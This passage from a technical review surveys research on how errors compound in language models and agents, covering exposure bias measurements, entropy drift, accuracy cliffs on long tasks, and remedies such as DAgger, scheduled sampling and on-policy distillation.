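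Some of the disagreement between papers comes from differences in how much training data they used. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) kept the original fixed set of 200,000 graphs and obtained lower scores for two earlier methods than their inventors had. It attributes the gap to the inventors' use of new graphs in every batch. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) again found that ordinary next-token training gave chance-level accuracy.

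Other researchers changed the order of generation by using masked diffusion models, which start with a blank answer and can fill in its tokens in any order. This could matter because, as *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) explains, a left-to-right model has to trace the entire arm back to the centre before it can write its first node. In *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026), diffusion models reached near-perfect accuracy by working backwards from the goal, although in some training runs they never learned that order.

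A change in training can fix this failure even if the model still generates left to right. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict several future tokens at once but still had them write one token at a time. On graphs with two arms, models trained the ordinary way stayed at 50% accuracy regardless of how much data they had. Training them to predict one extra token raised accuracy to 100% with 500,000 examples. They also proved that, in a small transformer, the extra prediction teaches the first layer to find the goal, so that the second layer can trace the path backwards from it.

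They also tried trees that branch at every node on the path, where the shortcut doesn't work. Ordinary training improved with more data, but multi-token training still did better in most settings. The gain varied widely on other problems. Predicting seven tokens instead of one raised accuracy from 60% to 65% on Countdown, a number puzzle, and from 10% to 87% on 3-SAT, where the task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions.

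Bachmann and Nagarajan conjectured that the same failure affects story writing, since an author must plan the backstory before writing the conflict that depends on it. Frydenlund doubts that the problem carries over to richer tasks, because it is so sensitive to small changes in the task. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (2025) extends the argument to a simple open-ended task, in which the model must name two siblings and then their parent. The natural method is to choose the parent first, but teacher forcing encourages the model to predict the second sibling from the first. By the paper's estimate, if each parent has n children, learning these pairings takes n times as many examples.

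## What measurements of language models show

In the chain with recovery, the outcome depends on how often a model makes a mistake and how often it recovers. Researchers have tried to measure these rates in real models since 2019, and three hypotheses predict different results. If errors are independent, a model is as likely to err after a mistake as before one. If errors cause more errors, its error rate rises once its own mistakes are in the context. If the model recovers, the rate rises after a mistake and then falls back. A model may also do worse with a long context even when the context contains no mistakes.

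### The dispute over exposure bias

Arora and colleagues had the 117-million-parameter GPT-2 continue 20,000 prompts, each 50 tokens from a Wikipedia article, to a length of up to 512 tokens. They measured the error at each position as the KL divergence between GPT-2's next-token probabilities and those of their stand-in expert, the GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. Let ε be the average error on genuine text and R the total error on text that GPT-2 generated. Without accumulation, R would be lε for a text of l tokens, so they measured accumulation by the relative excess, (R − lε)/(lε).

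The excess depended on the decoding rule. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, beam search keeps the five best partial texts, and a temperature of 1.2 makes improbable tokens somewhat more likely than in ordinary sampling.

| Decoding rule | Excess error | Growth in total error when length doubles | Repetition of four-token sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 61% | 2.5 times | 0.90 |
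| Beam search | 70% | 2.5 times | 0.81 |
| Sampling | 39% | 2.3 times | 0.19 |
| Sampling, temperature 1.2 | 25% | 2.2 times | 0.16 |

This growth is much closer to linear than to quadratic, although Arora and colleagues call it near-quadratic. In their plots, the excess rises roughly in proportion to length, so R/ε is about l + cl² for a small constant c. The third column uses this formula to give the factor by which R/ε grows when the length doubles to the full length. Linear growth would give a factor of 2 and quadratic growth a factor of 4. If R had reached T²ε at 512 tokens, the excess would have been about 51,000%.

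They also place R between Tε and T²ε, assuming that their loss is an upper bound on the 0-1 loss. Log loss is one, but it stops being one when the expert's own log loss is subtracted. If the expert writes *big* or *large* with equal probability and the model does the same, the KL divergence is 0, yet their choices still differ half the time. If the model instead gives the two words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the KL divergence is 0.02, which is below even the total variation distance of 0.1.

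The proof of the upper bound also requires a cost of at most 1 per step, but the KL divergence has no maximum. Suppose the expert is deterministic and the model gets the first token wrong with probability 0.1. After that mistake, it gives each of the expert's tokens a probability of 0.001. If it gets the first token right, it matches the expert exactly from then on. At T = 100, T²ε is about 10.5, but the expected total error is 68. The lower bound can fail too, because a model may do better on the texts it tends to write than on the expert's.

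The measured excess does not depend on this argument, but the experiment's design makes it harder to interpret. The GPT-2 model tested had not trained on the expert's Wikipedia text, so some of the error reflects a difference between Wikipedia and the rest of the web. Greedy decoding also departs from the probabilities the model learned, so some of its excess comes from the decoding rule rather than from teacher forcing. For plain sampling, the result is evidence that errors make later errors mildly more likely.

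He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) had reached a different conclusion three years earlier in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*. They trained a transformer on Wikipedia text and had it continue several kinds of prefix, including real text, text it had written itself, and real text with the words shuffled. If errors accumulate, the model should do clearly worse after its own text. With prefixes of 20 to 60 words, replacing the model's text with real text improved standard scores for the next 20 words by less than 1%. On one of those scores, the model did 6% to 10% better after real text than after shuffled text.

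Paid raters saw little difference either. On a scale from 0 to 5, they rated quality after a 60-word prefix at 3.61 on average when the prefix was genuine text and 3.59 when the model had written it. Their average ratings for consistency with the prefix were 3.93 and 3.80. The gaps were about the same with a 20-word prefix.

In the experiment closest to that of Arora et al., a large transformer served as the expert and a smaller one learned from samples of its text. The distance between their next-word probabilities was 1% to 3% greater after the smaller model's text than after the expert's, with no upward trend. Shuffling the expert's text raised this distance by almost 90%. He et al. also let the model continue from a shuffled prefix and found that the effect of the shuffling shrank as the model wrote more, which is direct evidence of recovery. One generator trained without teacher forcing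 did better after its own text than after the expert's, so errors below the supposed minimum of Tε are possible in practice.

Length explains part of the disagreement. If the excess under plain sampling rises linearly to 39% at 512 tokens, it is only about 5% over the first 60 tokens, and the error at the 60th token is about 9% above normal. That is still more than He and colleagues found, and they saw no rise between 20 and 60 words. But their distance measures are bounded, while the KL divergence can become very large when a model gives almost no probability to a token that the expert would use. Their smaller model was also far from its expert, with a perplexity (the exponential of the average log loss) of 84 on the Wikipedia test set, compared with 24 for the expert. When the error on genuine text is already large, a ratio is less able to reveal additional error, and He and colleagues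 point out that a model that ignores its context would pass their test.

### Entropy that rises as the model writes

Both studies required an expert whose probabilities were available for any prefix. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) avoids this requirement by comparing a model's entropy with its log loss on human text. The entropy at a position is the average log loss the model would incur on its own samples there. If the model is accurate, the two should be close at the end of a document as well as at the beginning.

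When three language models generated long texts, their uncertainty about the next word started close to its level on human text, then rose. GPT-2 had a perplexity of 23.7 on human text, which means it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 24 equally likely words. In its own long outputs, the corresponding figure rose to 61.2. The figure rose from 28.1 to 34.7 for another transformer and from 58.3 to 93.1 for a recurrent network.

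The evidence that errors accumulate is that the gap between a model's entropy and its log loss widens along the text. A gap alone would not show this, because a model that writes *big* with probability 0.6 where people write it with probability 0.5 has an entropy of 0.67 and a log loss of 0.71 at every such choice, however long the text. Braverman and colleagues use Pinsker's inequality to show that, for an excess log loss of ε per token, the gap can be at most about √(2εT) times the logarithm of the vocabulary size. With T = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, this limit exceeds the greatest entropy any model can have, so the drift is consistent with the theorem but not predicted by it.

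The drift persists in larger models. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) tested 19 base models (models not trained as chatbots) from four families, with up to 72 billion parameters. The models continued Wikipedia articles, stories and solutions to programming problems for up to 1,024 tokens, with 5,000 examples of each kind. As the text got longer, log loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly, while the entropy of the models' own text kept rising.

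In the newer model families, calibration error on prose scaled roughly as model size to the power −0.13, so a model ten times larger had about three quarters of the error. For code the exponent was about −0.35, so the same increase in size left less than half the error. In the older families, size made almost no difference for prose.

Cao and colleagues explain this with a simple model of derailment. A language model sometimes writes a token that it saw only once in training, and the unfamiliar context makes all its later predictions much more uncertain. If such a token has probability e at each step, this is the case of an error without recovery, so the average entropy rises linearly at first and the total excess grows quadratically.

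The theory also predicts how e falls with more data. If the frequency of the i-th most common word is proportional to 1/i^α, the probability of writing a word seen once among m training words is proportional to m^(1/α − 1). The measured α was 0.92 for Wikipedia, 1.11 for stories and 1.5 for code, so the predicted exponents are 0.09, −0.10 and −0.33. With an exponent of −0.10, reducing the error to a tenth would take ten billion times as much data. The predictions are close to the measured exponents, but three datasets are too few to rule out other explanations for the difference between prose and code.

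These results suggest that when base models sample from their unmodified probabilities, errors lead to more errors and the models do not fully recover. The results measure uncertainty rather than mistakes, and a model can be uncertain among several good continuations. Few products generate text this way. Cao and colleagues found that lowering the temperature to between 0.8 and 0.95 reduced entropy, as did instruction tuning, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. The largest instruction-tuned models had too little entropy. Both changes made the models more stable but raised the log loss on human text, because the models gave less probability to some of the things people write.

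This trade-off is avoidable in principle. Cao and colleagues prove that one can match entropy to log loss without raising the log loss, by making a token less likely when the text that would follow it has high expected entropy. The proof assumes that a learned predictor can estimate this future entropy accurately. The procedure needs a separate predictor for every position and every candidate token, which makes it impractical.

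### Small differences that grow

Noise in training can also have large effects on rollouts. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, estimates each update from a small random batch of data, so the weights keep changing slightly at random even late in training. In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) cloned an expert that controlled a simulated walking figure, using 1,000 recorded runs of 1,000 steps each. The reward in rollouts swung widely, sometimes from one update to the next, even though the error on held-out recordings fell smoothly.

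The problem was deliberately easy. The expert was deterministic, the learner's network could represent it, and data were plentiful. The swings continued even when every update used fresh recordings, so a shortage of data did not cause them. Larger batches and a lower learning rate reduced the swings but took much more computing time. Keeping a running average of the weights worked better and added almost no computing time.

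Block and colleagues then trained transformers with 270 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. In one story, a boy and his dog find a ball. With greedy decoding and the weights from update 15,035, the two fight over it. With the weights from update 15,036 they share it, at 15,038 a frog brings it out of a pit, and by 15,040 they are fighting again. The versions first differ at a single word, where one set of weights assigns slightly more probability to *the* and the next assigns more to *it*.

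Growing differences made the walking figure fall, but the stories are all acceptable, and Block and colleagues measured how much they differed, not their quality. The text experiment therefore shows that small differences grow along a text, which is a condition for errors to cause further errors, but it does not show that later text is worse.

Performance can also fall with length for reasons unrelated to feedback, such as the growing complexity of the expert's task in Foster and colleagues' bracket-completion experiment. An experiment has to hold the difficulty of each step constant to separate these causes.

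### Long tasks with easy steps

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on keeping a running total. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of several common five-letter words. In every turn it gets one or more of these words, looks up their numbers and adds them to the total. The model needs no plan or outside knowledge, and the last turn is no harder than the first.

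Task accuracy is the share of runs without any mistake so far. Turn accuracy is the share of turns in which the model updates its previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong. A wrong total makes every later total wrong, much as a wrong label does in Kääriäinen's example, but turn accuracy counts only new mistakes.

Without written reasoning, most of the models were almost always right on the first turn. Even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. If its turn accuracy had stayed at 99%, half of its runs would have had no mistakes through about turn 69. Turn accuracy fell as the runs went on.

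To separate the effect of earlier errors from that of length, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history in which they controlled the share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history had no errors, smaller models were still less accurate than at turn 1, so length alone reduced their accuracy. This effect shrank as models grew, and models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect. But the models, including the largest, became less accurate as the share of wrong answers rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. It is the clearest evidence that errors cause more errors, because the experiment varied the share of errors while keeping the length the same.

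However, self-conditioning cannot explain the early fall in task accuracy, because the share of flawless runs depends only on how the model behaves after a correct history, as in LeCun's formula. Self-conditioning determines how many mistakes follow the first.

The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason in writing before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had trained these models to produce the right result rather than the most likely continuation of the context. The written reasoning also did not refer back to earlier answers. The reasoning from previous turns was no longer in the context, which may have helped.

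Other remedies had mixed results. Hiding all but the most recent turns helped models without written reasoning, but this works only when the task does not depend on older information. Telling models to check their previous total before each update raised the Gemma 3 models' accuracy at first, but their performance collapsed after the checks filled their context. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing because they often made mistakes during the check.

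Sinha and colleagues also measured the largest number of additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. The last column of the table shows the error rate per addition that this would imply if errors were independent and equally likely at every addition.

| Model (2025) | Additions in one turn | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,750 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,940 |
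| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,720 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

Without written reasoning, even very large models failed beyond about six additions. The implied error rates already reflect any corrections the models made while reasoning, so the models may have made mistakes more often than these rates suggest. A network could in theory add many numbers in parallel, so Sinha and colleagues repeated the test with products of 2 × 2 matrices, which are probably harder to compute in parallel. Models could not multiply two matrices without written reasoning, but with it they again handled much longer chains.

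### An accuracy cliff

*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* uses even more repetitive tasks. Models had to replace each letter in a string with the next one in the alphabet, add two long numbers, or multiply two strings of Pauli operators (symbols from quantum mechanics) position by position. The paper tests GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, Grok 4 and Claude 4 Sonnet without tools, usually on 100 problems at each length.

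With a constant error rate, the share of completely correct answers would fall exponentially with the length N. For all 19 combinations of model and task, the data rejected this. Accuracy stayed high for short strings and then dropped sharply. The paper describes the curves with the formula

P(correct) = exp(−β₀ N α^(N−1)),

where β₀ is the error rate for a single step and α is an accumulation factor. If α is 1, the curve is exponential. The fitted values lay between 1.003 and 1.10, and half of the answers were correct at lengths between 7 and 344, depending on the model and the task.

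An α slightly above 1 is enough to cause a sharp drop in performance because the formula raises α to a high power. The table compares α = 1.01 with a constant rate when both give 50% at 100 steps.

| Length | Constant error rate | α = 1.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 84% | 92% |
| 50 | 71% | 81% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 25% | 2% |

The data support a sharp drop in accuracy more strongly than they support the formula. Three other curves with a sharp drop fitted about as well, and one of them was the best choice for 14 of the 19 combinations. All four curves gave nearly the same length at which half the answers are correct. The accumulation factors are therefore a convenient description, but the data do not establish that the error rate grows exponentially.

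The share of flawless answers depends only on the error rate at each step when all earlier steps are right, so it does not support the paper's inference that earlier errors affect later steps. For this share to fall faster than exponentially, that error rate has to be higher in longer problems or at later positions. Variation in difficulty between problems cannot explain the faster fall either, because it makes the curve flatter than an exponential. Mistakes in the models' hidden reasoning might play a part, but they cannot be detected from the final answers. The most likely explanation is that length itself raises the error rate, as it did for the smaller models in the experiment with flawless histories. Each prompt contained ten problems, so the models' replies were about ten times as long as a single problem of length N would require.

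An experiment with split tasks supports this reading. If the error rate were constant, splitting a problem would not help, because two halves that each succeed with probability e^(−βN/2) both succeed with probability e^(−βN), the same as for the whole problem. Splitting the Pauli strings in two raised the length at which Gemini 2.5 Pro got half its answers right from about 80 to 136, and splitting them in three raised it to 155. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash lost much of the benefit because it often made mistakes when combining correct parts.

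The paper also offers a statistical model, borrowed from the physics of magnets, in which every position in the answer influences every other with random strength. The model produces a cliff because it assumes that the combined influence grows with the square of the answer's length. The cliff disappears under the normalisation physicists usually choose.

### Local and distant dependencies

How far a mistake spreads may depend on the kind of text. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, published in July 2026, introduces a dependency kernel, a table of how much each token depends on each other token once all the rest are known. It claims that errors in code stay local because most dependencies are between neighbouring tokens, whereas an early choice in a poem can affect everything after it. If dependencies reach only a few positions, earlier errors can add only limited damage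 per token. The paper proves that if every token depends on many distant ones, earlier errors make the chance of an acceptable output fall exponentially faster than it otherwise would.

The proofs assume that this additional damage is proportional to the strength of the dependencies and, as before, that later tokens never undo an error. Under these assumptions, each error makes later errors more likely unless an outside checker intervenes. The paper proves that a checker that repairs a faulty prefix slows the decay, and argues that such checkers suit code better than poetry. Brackets and data types can be tested as soon as the code is written, but a rhyme can't be judged until the second line is written.

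The paper's data give this limited support. The paper estimates dependencies among the first 32 positions of the target answers in five benchmarks. Answers to programming and mathematics problems had mostly short-range dependencies, while news summaries and stories had weak dependencies across the whole range. These dependencies are properties of the texts, and the paper does not measure how mistakes spread when a model writes. Some mistakes in code also affect distant parts of a program, as when a function near the top returns the wrong type. The finding that larger models drift less in code than in prose is consistent with this account, but also with the account based on rare words.

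### Agents and the half-life of success

Agents take many steps and see the results of their actions, so they have more chances both to make mistakes and to notice them. Sinha and colleagues read annotated records of failed runs on three agent benchmarks and found that agents repeated or built on their earlier mistakes in roughly 20% of the failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. Classifying failures this way is subjective, and because the sample contains only failed runs, it can't be used to measure how often agents recovered from mistakes.

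Most other evidence on agents concerns success rates for tasks of different lengths. The simplest model assumes a constant hazard, meaning that the agent has the same chance of failing for good in every minute of the task. The probability of success then halves with each additional stretch of length h:

P(success) = 2^(−t/h).

Here t is usually the time a skilled person would need for the task, and h is the agent's half-life. This is LeCun's formula with minutes of human work in place of tokens. Toby Ord argued in 2025 that this version of the formula accounts for much of the pattern in results from METR, which measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete.

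The model makes a testable prediction that an agent will succeed 80% of the time on tasks 0.32 times as long as its half-life, and 99% of the time on tasks about 0.0145 times as long. For an agent with a half-life of ten hours, those lengths would be a little over three hours and less than nine minutes.

The first of these ratios changes if the hazard is not constant. With the accuracy cliff for α = 1.01, the ratio is 0.52. If half the tasks have a half-life of one hour and half have a half-life of ten hours, it is about 0.25, because the easy tasks keep the average success rate up at long durations. A set of tasks with both features could have a ratio near 0.32 even if no single task had a constant hazard. A constant hazard that fits the average success rate well is therefore only weak evidence that errors are independent.

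METR's best-known figure is the length of software task that a model completes half the time. Sinha and colleagues report that this length was doubling every seven months for the leading models in 2025. Under a constant hazard, the rate of fatal errors must then halve every seven months, falling about elevenfold in two years. Sinha and colleagues express this in terms of accuracy per step. A model needs 93.3% accuracy per step to complete half of its 10-step tasks, 99.3% for 100-step tasks, and 99.93% for 1,000-step tasks. These gains look smaller and smaller on a test of single steps, although each one lets the model complete half of its tasks at ten times the length.

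The half-life depends only on errors that the agent never repairs, so it is a poor measure of how often the agent makes mistakes. An agent that makes one mistake for every ten minutes of human work and repairs 99% of them has a half-life of about 11.5 hours, and so does one that makes a hundredth as many mistakes and repairs none. Success rates alone are therefore not enough to distinguish an agent that makes independent errors and never repairs them from one that makes frequent errors and repairs most of them.

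If an agent completes half of the software tasks that would take a person a working day, and writes 500,000 tokens for each, its rate of fatal errors is about 1.4 per million tokens. LeCun's argument is usually illustrated with much higher error rates, such as one in a hundred, and the agent could not succeed this often if errors at those rates were beyond repair. But its success rate does not limit how many fixable mistakes it makes, and software offers many chances to fix them, because a program that does not compile or fails a test reveals the mistake soon after it happens.

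A long computer-checked proof is even less informative about the rate of mistakes. The checker accepts a proof only if every step is valid, so the accepted proof doesn't show how many invalid steps the model tried. It shows only that the model and checker together can produce a proof of that length. Estimating the error rate per step would also require a record of the rejected attempts, and estimating the reliability of the whole process would require a record of the runs that never produced a proof.

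## Training a model on its own outputs

A model that learns only from correct sequences has no examples of what to do after its own mistakes. The classical remedy is to let the learner act, record the states it reaches, and ask the expert what to do in them. Ross and Bagnell proposed two methods of this kind in 2010, forward training and SMILe, and DAgger soon followed. On-policy distillation, which several AI developers now use, applies the same idea to language models.

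### Forward training and SMILe

Forward training learns a separate policy for each step. The first policy trains in the expert's starting states. The trainer then runs it for one step, asks the expert for the right action in each resulting state, and trains the second policy on those actions. After T rounds, every policy has trained on the states where it will be used. The training error then estimates ε′, the error in the learner's own rollouts, and the uTε bound applies.

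In the three-state process, suppose the first policy still enters s₂ in 10% of runs. The second policy's training data include s₂ and the expert's action there, so the learner returns to s₁ at once. The expected cost at T = 100 falls from 10 to 0.1. But a text of 1,000 tokens would need 1,000 policies trained in order, and the trainer could not stop early.

SMILe replaces the sequence of policies with a random mixture. At first the expert makes every decision. In round n, SMILe trains a new policy on the states that the current mixture visits and gives it a probability α(1 − α)^(n−1) of acting at each step, taken from the expert's share. At the end, SMILe removes the expert and scales up the other shares so that they sum to one. With α = 0.1 and 20 rounds, the first learned policy makes 11% of the decisions and the last makes 1.5%, although the first was trained only on the expert's states.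 Ross and colleagues object that some policies in the mixture are worse than others, which can make the controller unstable. SMILe's guarantee also requires on the order of T² log T rounds.

### DAgger and no-regret learning

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, learns a single policy and keeps all the data it collects:

1. Record some of the expert's runs and train a policy on them.
2. Run the current policy and record the states it visits.
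3. Ask the expert for its action in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Repeat from step 2, and finally keep the policy that does best in validation.

During step 2, the learner's own actions determine the next state. In one variant, the expert takes over at random for some of the early steps, so that a poor first policy does not fill the data with states that later policies never visit.

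The guarantee comes from online learning, in which a learner commits to a policy in every round and only then sees that round's loss function. Its regret is its average loss minus that of the best single policy in hindsight. A no-regret method is one whose regret goes to zero as the rounds continue. In DAgger, the loss function of round i is

ℓᵢ(π) = E[ℓ(s, π)], with s drawn from the states that πᵢ visits,

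so ℓᵢ(πᵢ) is the loss of πᵢ in its own rollouts. Training on the combined data means choosing the policy with the lowest total loss over all past rounds. This is a known online method called follow-the-leader, and it has no regret if the loss is strongly convex (curved upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount).

Let ε_N be the average loss of the best single policy over N rounds, and γ_N the regret. The N policies then have an average loss of at most ε_N + γ_N in their own states, and the best of them is no worse than the average. If ℓ is at least as large as the 0-1 loss, the uTε bound gives

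J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uT(ε_N + γ_N)

for that policy. The regret shrinks almost as fast as 1/N, so a number of rounds of order uT, up to logarithms, reduces uTγ_N to a constant. This count assumes unlimited runs in each round. With only a few runs per round, the proof needs a number of rounds of order u²T².

The guarantee assumes a strongly convex loss, which holds for regularised linear models but not for neural networks. It is also useful only when ε_N is small, which requires that one policy can match the expert in all the states that the N policies visited, including those that the poor early policies reached.

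### Karts, Mario and handwriting

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games and a reading task, using 20 rounds of training for each. In Super Tux Kart, a linear controller steered from small colour images, and a person supplied the correct steering. The track floats in space, so a kart can fall off at any point. A controller trained only to copy the person's laps did not improve with more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike. SMILe's controller still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds. DAgger's controller almost never fell after 5 rounds and did not fall at all after 15.

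In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. With behaviour cloning, Mario often got stuck against an obstacle, because the planner always jumped from some distance away and its recordings contained no examples of getting free. With DAgger, Mario travelled 2,980 units on average, about 70% of a stage, and 3,030 when the planner shared control in early rounds.

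The gain was much smaller for handwriting. A classifier that labeled each letter separately got 82% of letters right. Adding the previous letter as an input raised this to 83.6% with teacher forcing and 85.5% with DAgger. Only a small part of the input depended on earlier predictions, and each letter's image provided new evidence.

The kart result shows that a linear controller could drive the track well, but not that it could reproduce the person's steering exactly. Such a learner can do the task without being able to copy the expert, a distinction that also matters for language models.

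### Scheduled sampling and sequence-level training

In 2015 Bengio and colleagues applied a similar idea, called scheduled sampling, to neural sequence models. During training, the model receives either the true previous token or one it sampled itself, and the share of its own tokens rises over time. The target is always the next token of the recorded text.

This is sound for a tagger, since the annotation gives the right label whatever the tagger wrote before, but not for text, as the machine-learning researcher Ferenc Huszár objected in the same year. Suppose half of the recordings read *New York* and half read *Los Angeles*, and the model always trains on its own first word. When it samples *New*, the recording is equally likely to continue with *York* or *Angeles*, because the recording does not depend on the model's choice. The log loss is lowest if the model gives each word a probability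 of one half, and the model then writes *New Angeles* or *Los York* half the time. If it sees the true first word in half of the cases during training, it still writes one of these wrong names 25% of the time. Teacher forcing would reduce this to zero. DAgger would also avoid the error, because an expert asked what follows *New* would answer *York*.

Ranzato and colleagues introduced sequence-level training for recurrent networks at about the same time. It does not need a correct next token for each prefix. Training starts with log loss and gradually switches to reinforcement learning, which rewards a finished output based on a measure such as overlap with a reference translation. But the reward is a single number for the whole output, so it does not identify the tokens at fault.

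### A teacher that scores the student's text

Another language model can supply what scheduled sampling lacks, since it gives next-token probabilities after any prefix. In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and a teacher model scores each of its tokens. If π is the student and π* the teacher, the usual loss is

E[Σₜ (ln π(yₜ | prefix) − ln π*(yₜ | prefix))], with y drawn from π.

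This is the reverse KL divergence between whole outputs. Teacher forcing on the teacher's text minimises the forward divergence, with the two models swapped. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), the most common version compares the models only on the token the student sampled. Others compare them on the student's most probable tokens. They can also be compared over the whole vocabulary, but *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026) identifies the memory this uses as a bottleneck for long outputs.

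Updating the student also changes which prefixes it generates, but the usual training step ignores this effect, as *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) notes. As in DAgger, the step therefore scores each token only on its own mismatch with the teacher, not on the mistakes it leads to. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post from October 2025, reports no improvement from counting later tokens as well.

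The same post illustrates the feedback with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student does the arithmetic without accounting for the ice melting. The teacher's scores penalise the tokens that begin the wrong line of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, because it is entirely predictable from the text before it. A human driver asked for advice at the edge of the road would steer back, whereas this teacher assigns high probability to a wrong ending once the text has gone wrong. Its feedback can therefore discourage the first mistake without showing the student how to recover from it.

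### Results and compute costs

The Qwen3 Technical Report compares two ways to improve a small model that had already been trained on a larger model's answers. Thinking Machines quotes the report's figures for AIME'24, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions.

| | No further training | With reinforcement learning | With on-policy distillation |
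|---|---|---|---|
| GPU hours | Not reported | 17,920 | 1,800 |
| AIME'24 | 55.0% | 67.6% | 74.4% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 55.6% | 61.3% | 63.3% |

Thinking Machines then ran its own version, starting with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that scored 60% on AIME'24 after fine-tuning on 400,000 recorded solutions. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation, using about 77,000 prompts, raised the score to 70%. By extrapolation, ordinary fine-tuning would have needed about two million solutions to reach 70%. That would take 9 times as much computation as distillation if the solutions already exist, and about 30 times as much if the teacher has to generate them. Both ratios depend on the extrapolation, and the ten-point gain corresponds to only three of the test's 30 problems.

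Comparisons with reinforcement learning also leave out the training needed to produce the teacher. In another of the post's experiments, a student trained by distillation matched its teacher in under 10 steps, but the teacher had first taken 70 steps of reinforcement learning to reach that level.

The method has spread quickly. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra learned from more than ten specialised teacher models, each of which scored text that Nemotron had generated. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) describes training a 35-billion-parameter model on a single machine with eight GPUs to reason more briefly without loss of performance.

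*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* finds that even a strong teacher helps only when its patterns of reasoning are compatible with the student's and it offers abilities that the student's earlier training did not cover.

### Corrections and rewards

Another reason an agent that operates a website needs expert advice is that its states depend on how the site responds. Recordings of a competent agent therefore contain few failed commands and few of the pages that follow them. Ishmam and Marino supply some of the missing data by having a stronger model rewrite the small model's failed steps. This is close to DAgger, except that the expert corrects only the steps that failed. A 30-step run may need one correction instead of 30 labels, but a person or program has to identify the failed step.

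Corrections of this kind work best when the agent can still repair the damage. If it has sent an email to the wrong person, advice about the next step comes too late, as in CLIFF. DAgger also counts a harmless extra click and an irreversible purchase as one mistake each. A later method by Ross and Bagnell, AggreVaTe, instead records the long-run loss from each action if the expert takes over afterwards. That information is harder to obtain, because the learner normally does not observe the losses.

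Reinforcement learning also trains a model in states it reaches itself, but uses a reward instead of an expert. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to compute the parity of 50 bits. A quarter of the training texts showed a running result after each bit, and the rest gave only the answer. After millions of texts, a quarter of the model's samples contained the steps and were correct, and the rest gave only a guess. With greedy decoding, the model always gave the short answer and was right half the time. Brief reinforcement learning raised greedy accuracy to 100%.

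The change is fast because all of the long answers are right, but only half of the short ones are. If training keeps only the correct samples, the share of long answers rises from 25% to 40%, 57% and 73% over three rounds. Greedy decoding switches to the long form once its share passes one third. Accuracy rises with answer length because the model gives more of the long answers it could already produce, not because it learns to repair mistakes.

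### What explains the gains

There is little theoretical reason to credit these results to slower error growth. Foster and colleagues proved that interaction brings no general gain when the policy class contains the expert and shares parameters across steps. When the class does not contain the expert, the order-T barrier still applies to some interactive methods, including forward training. Rohatgi and colleagues proved this for any learner that chooses its policy for each step from the expert's behaviour up to that step and its own earlier choices. Their proof assumes separate parameters for every step.

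In *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) tested the case in which the student can represent the teacher. They improved a small model by reinforcement learning, used the result as the teacher, and trained the original model to imitate it. On a number puzzle and two sets of mathematics problems, ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's answers matched the teacher, and on-policy distillation was neither more accurate nor faster. When the answers came from a source the student could not represent, such as a much larger model, fine-tuning fell well short of that source.

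This is the best evidence against compounding error as the main explanation, because in both cases the fine-tuned student trained on prefixes it had not generated. It also counts against richer feedback or a different objective as sufficient causes, because on-policy distillation had both in the first case and gained nothing from them.

The choice of objective matters more when the student cannot match the teacher. Suppose the teacher gives two good answers, each half the time. One student always gives the first answer. Another gives each good answer a quarter of the time and spends the other half writing nonsense that the teacher would never write. The forward divergence is infinite for the first student and 0.69 for the second, so minimizing log loss selects the second. The reverse divergence is 0.69 for the first and infinite for the second. If the student could copy the teacher exactly,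 both divergences would be zero for the same policy, and the choice between them would matter much less.

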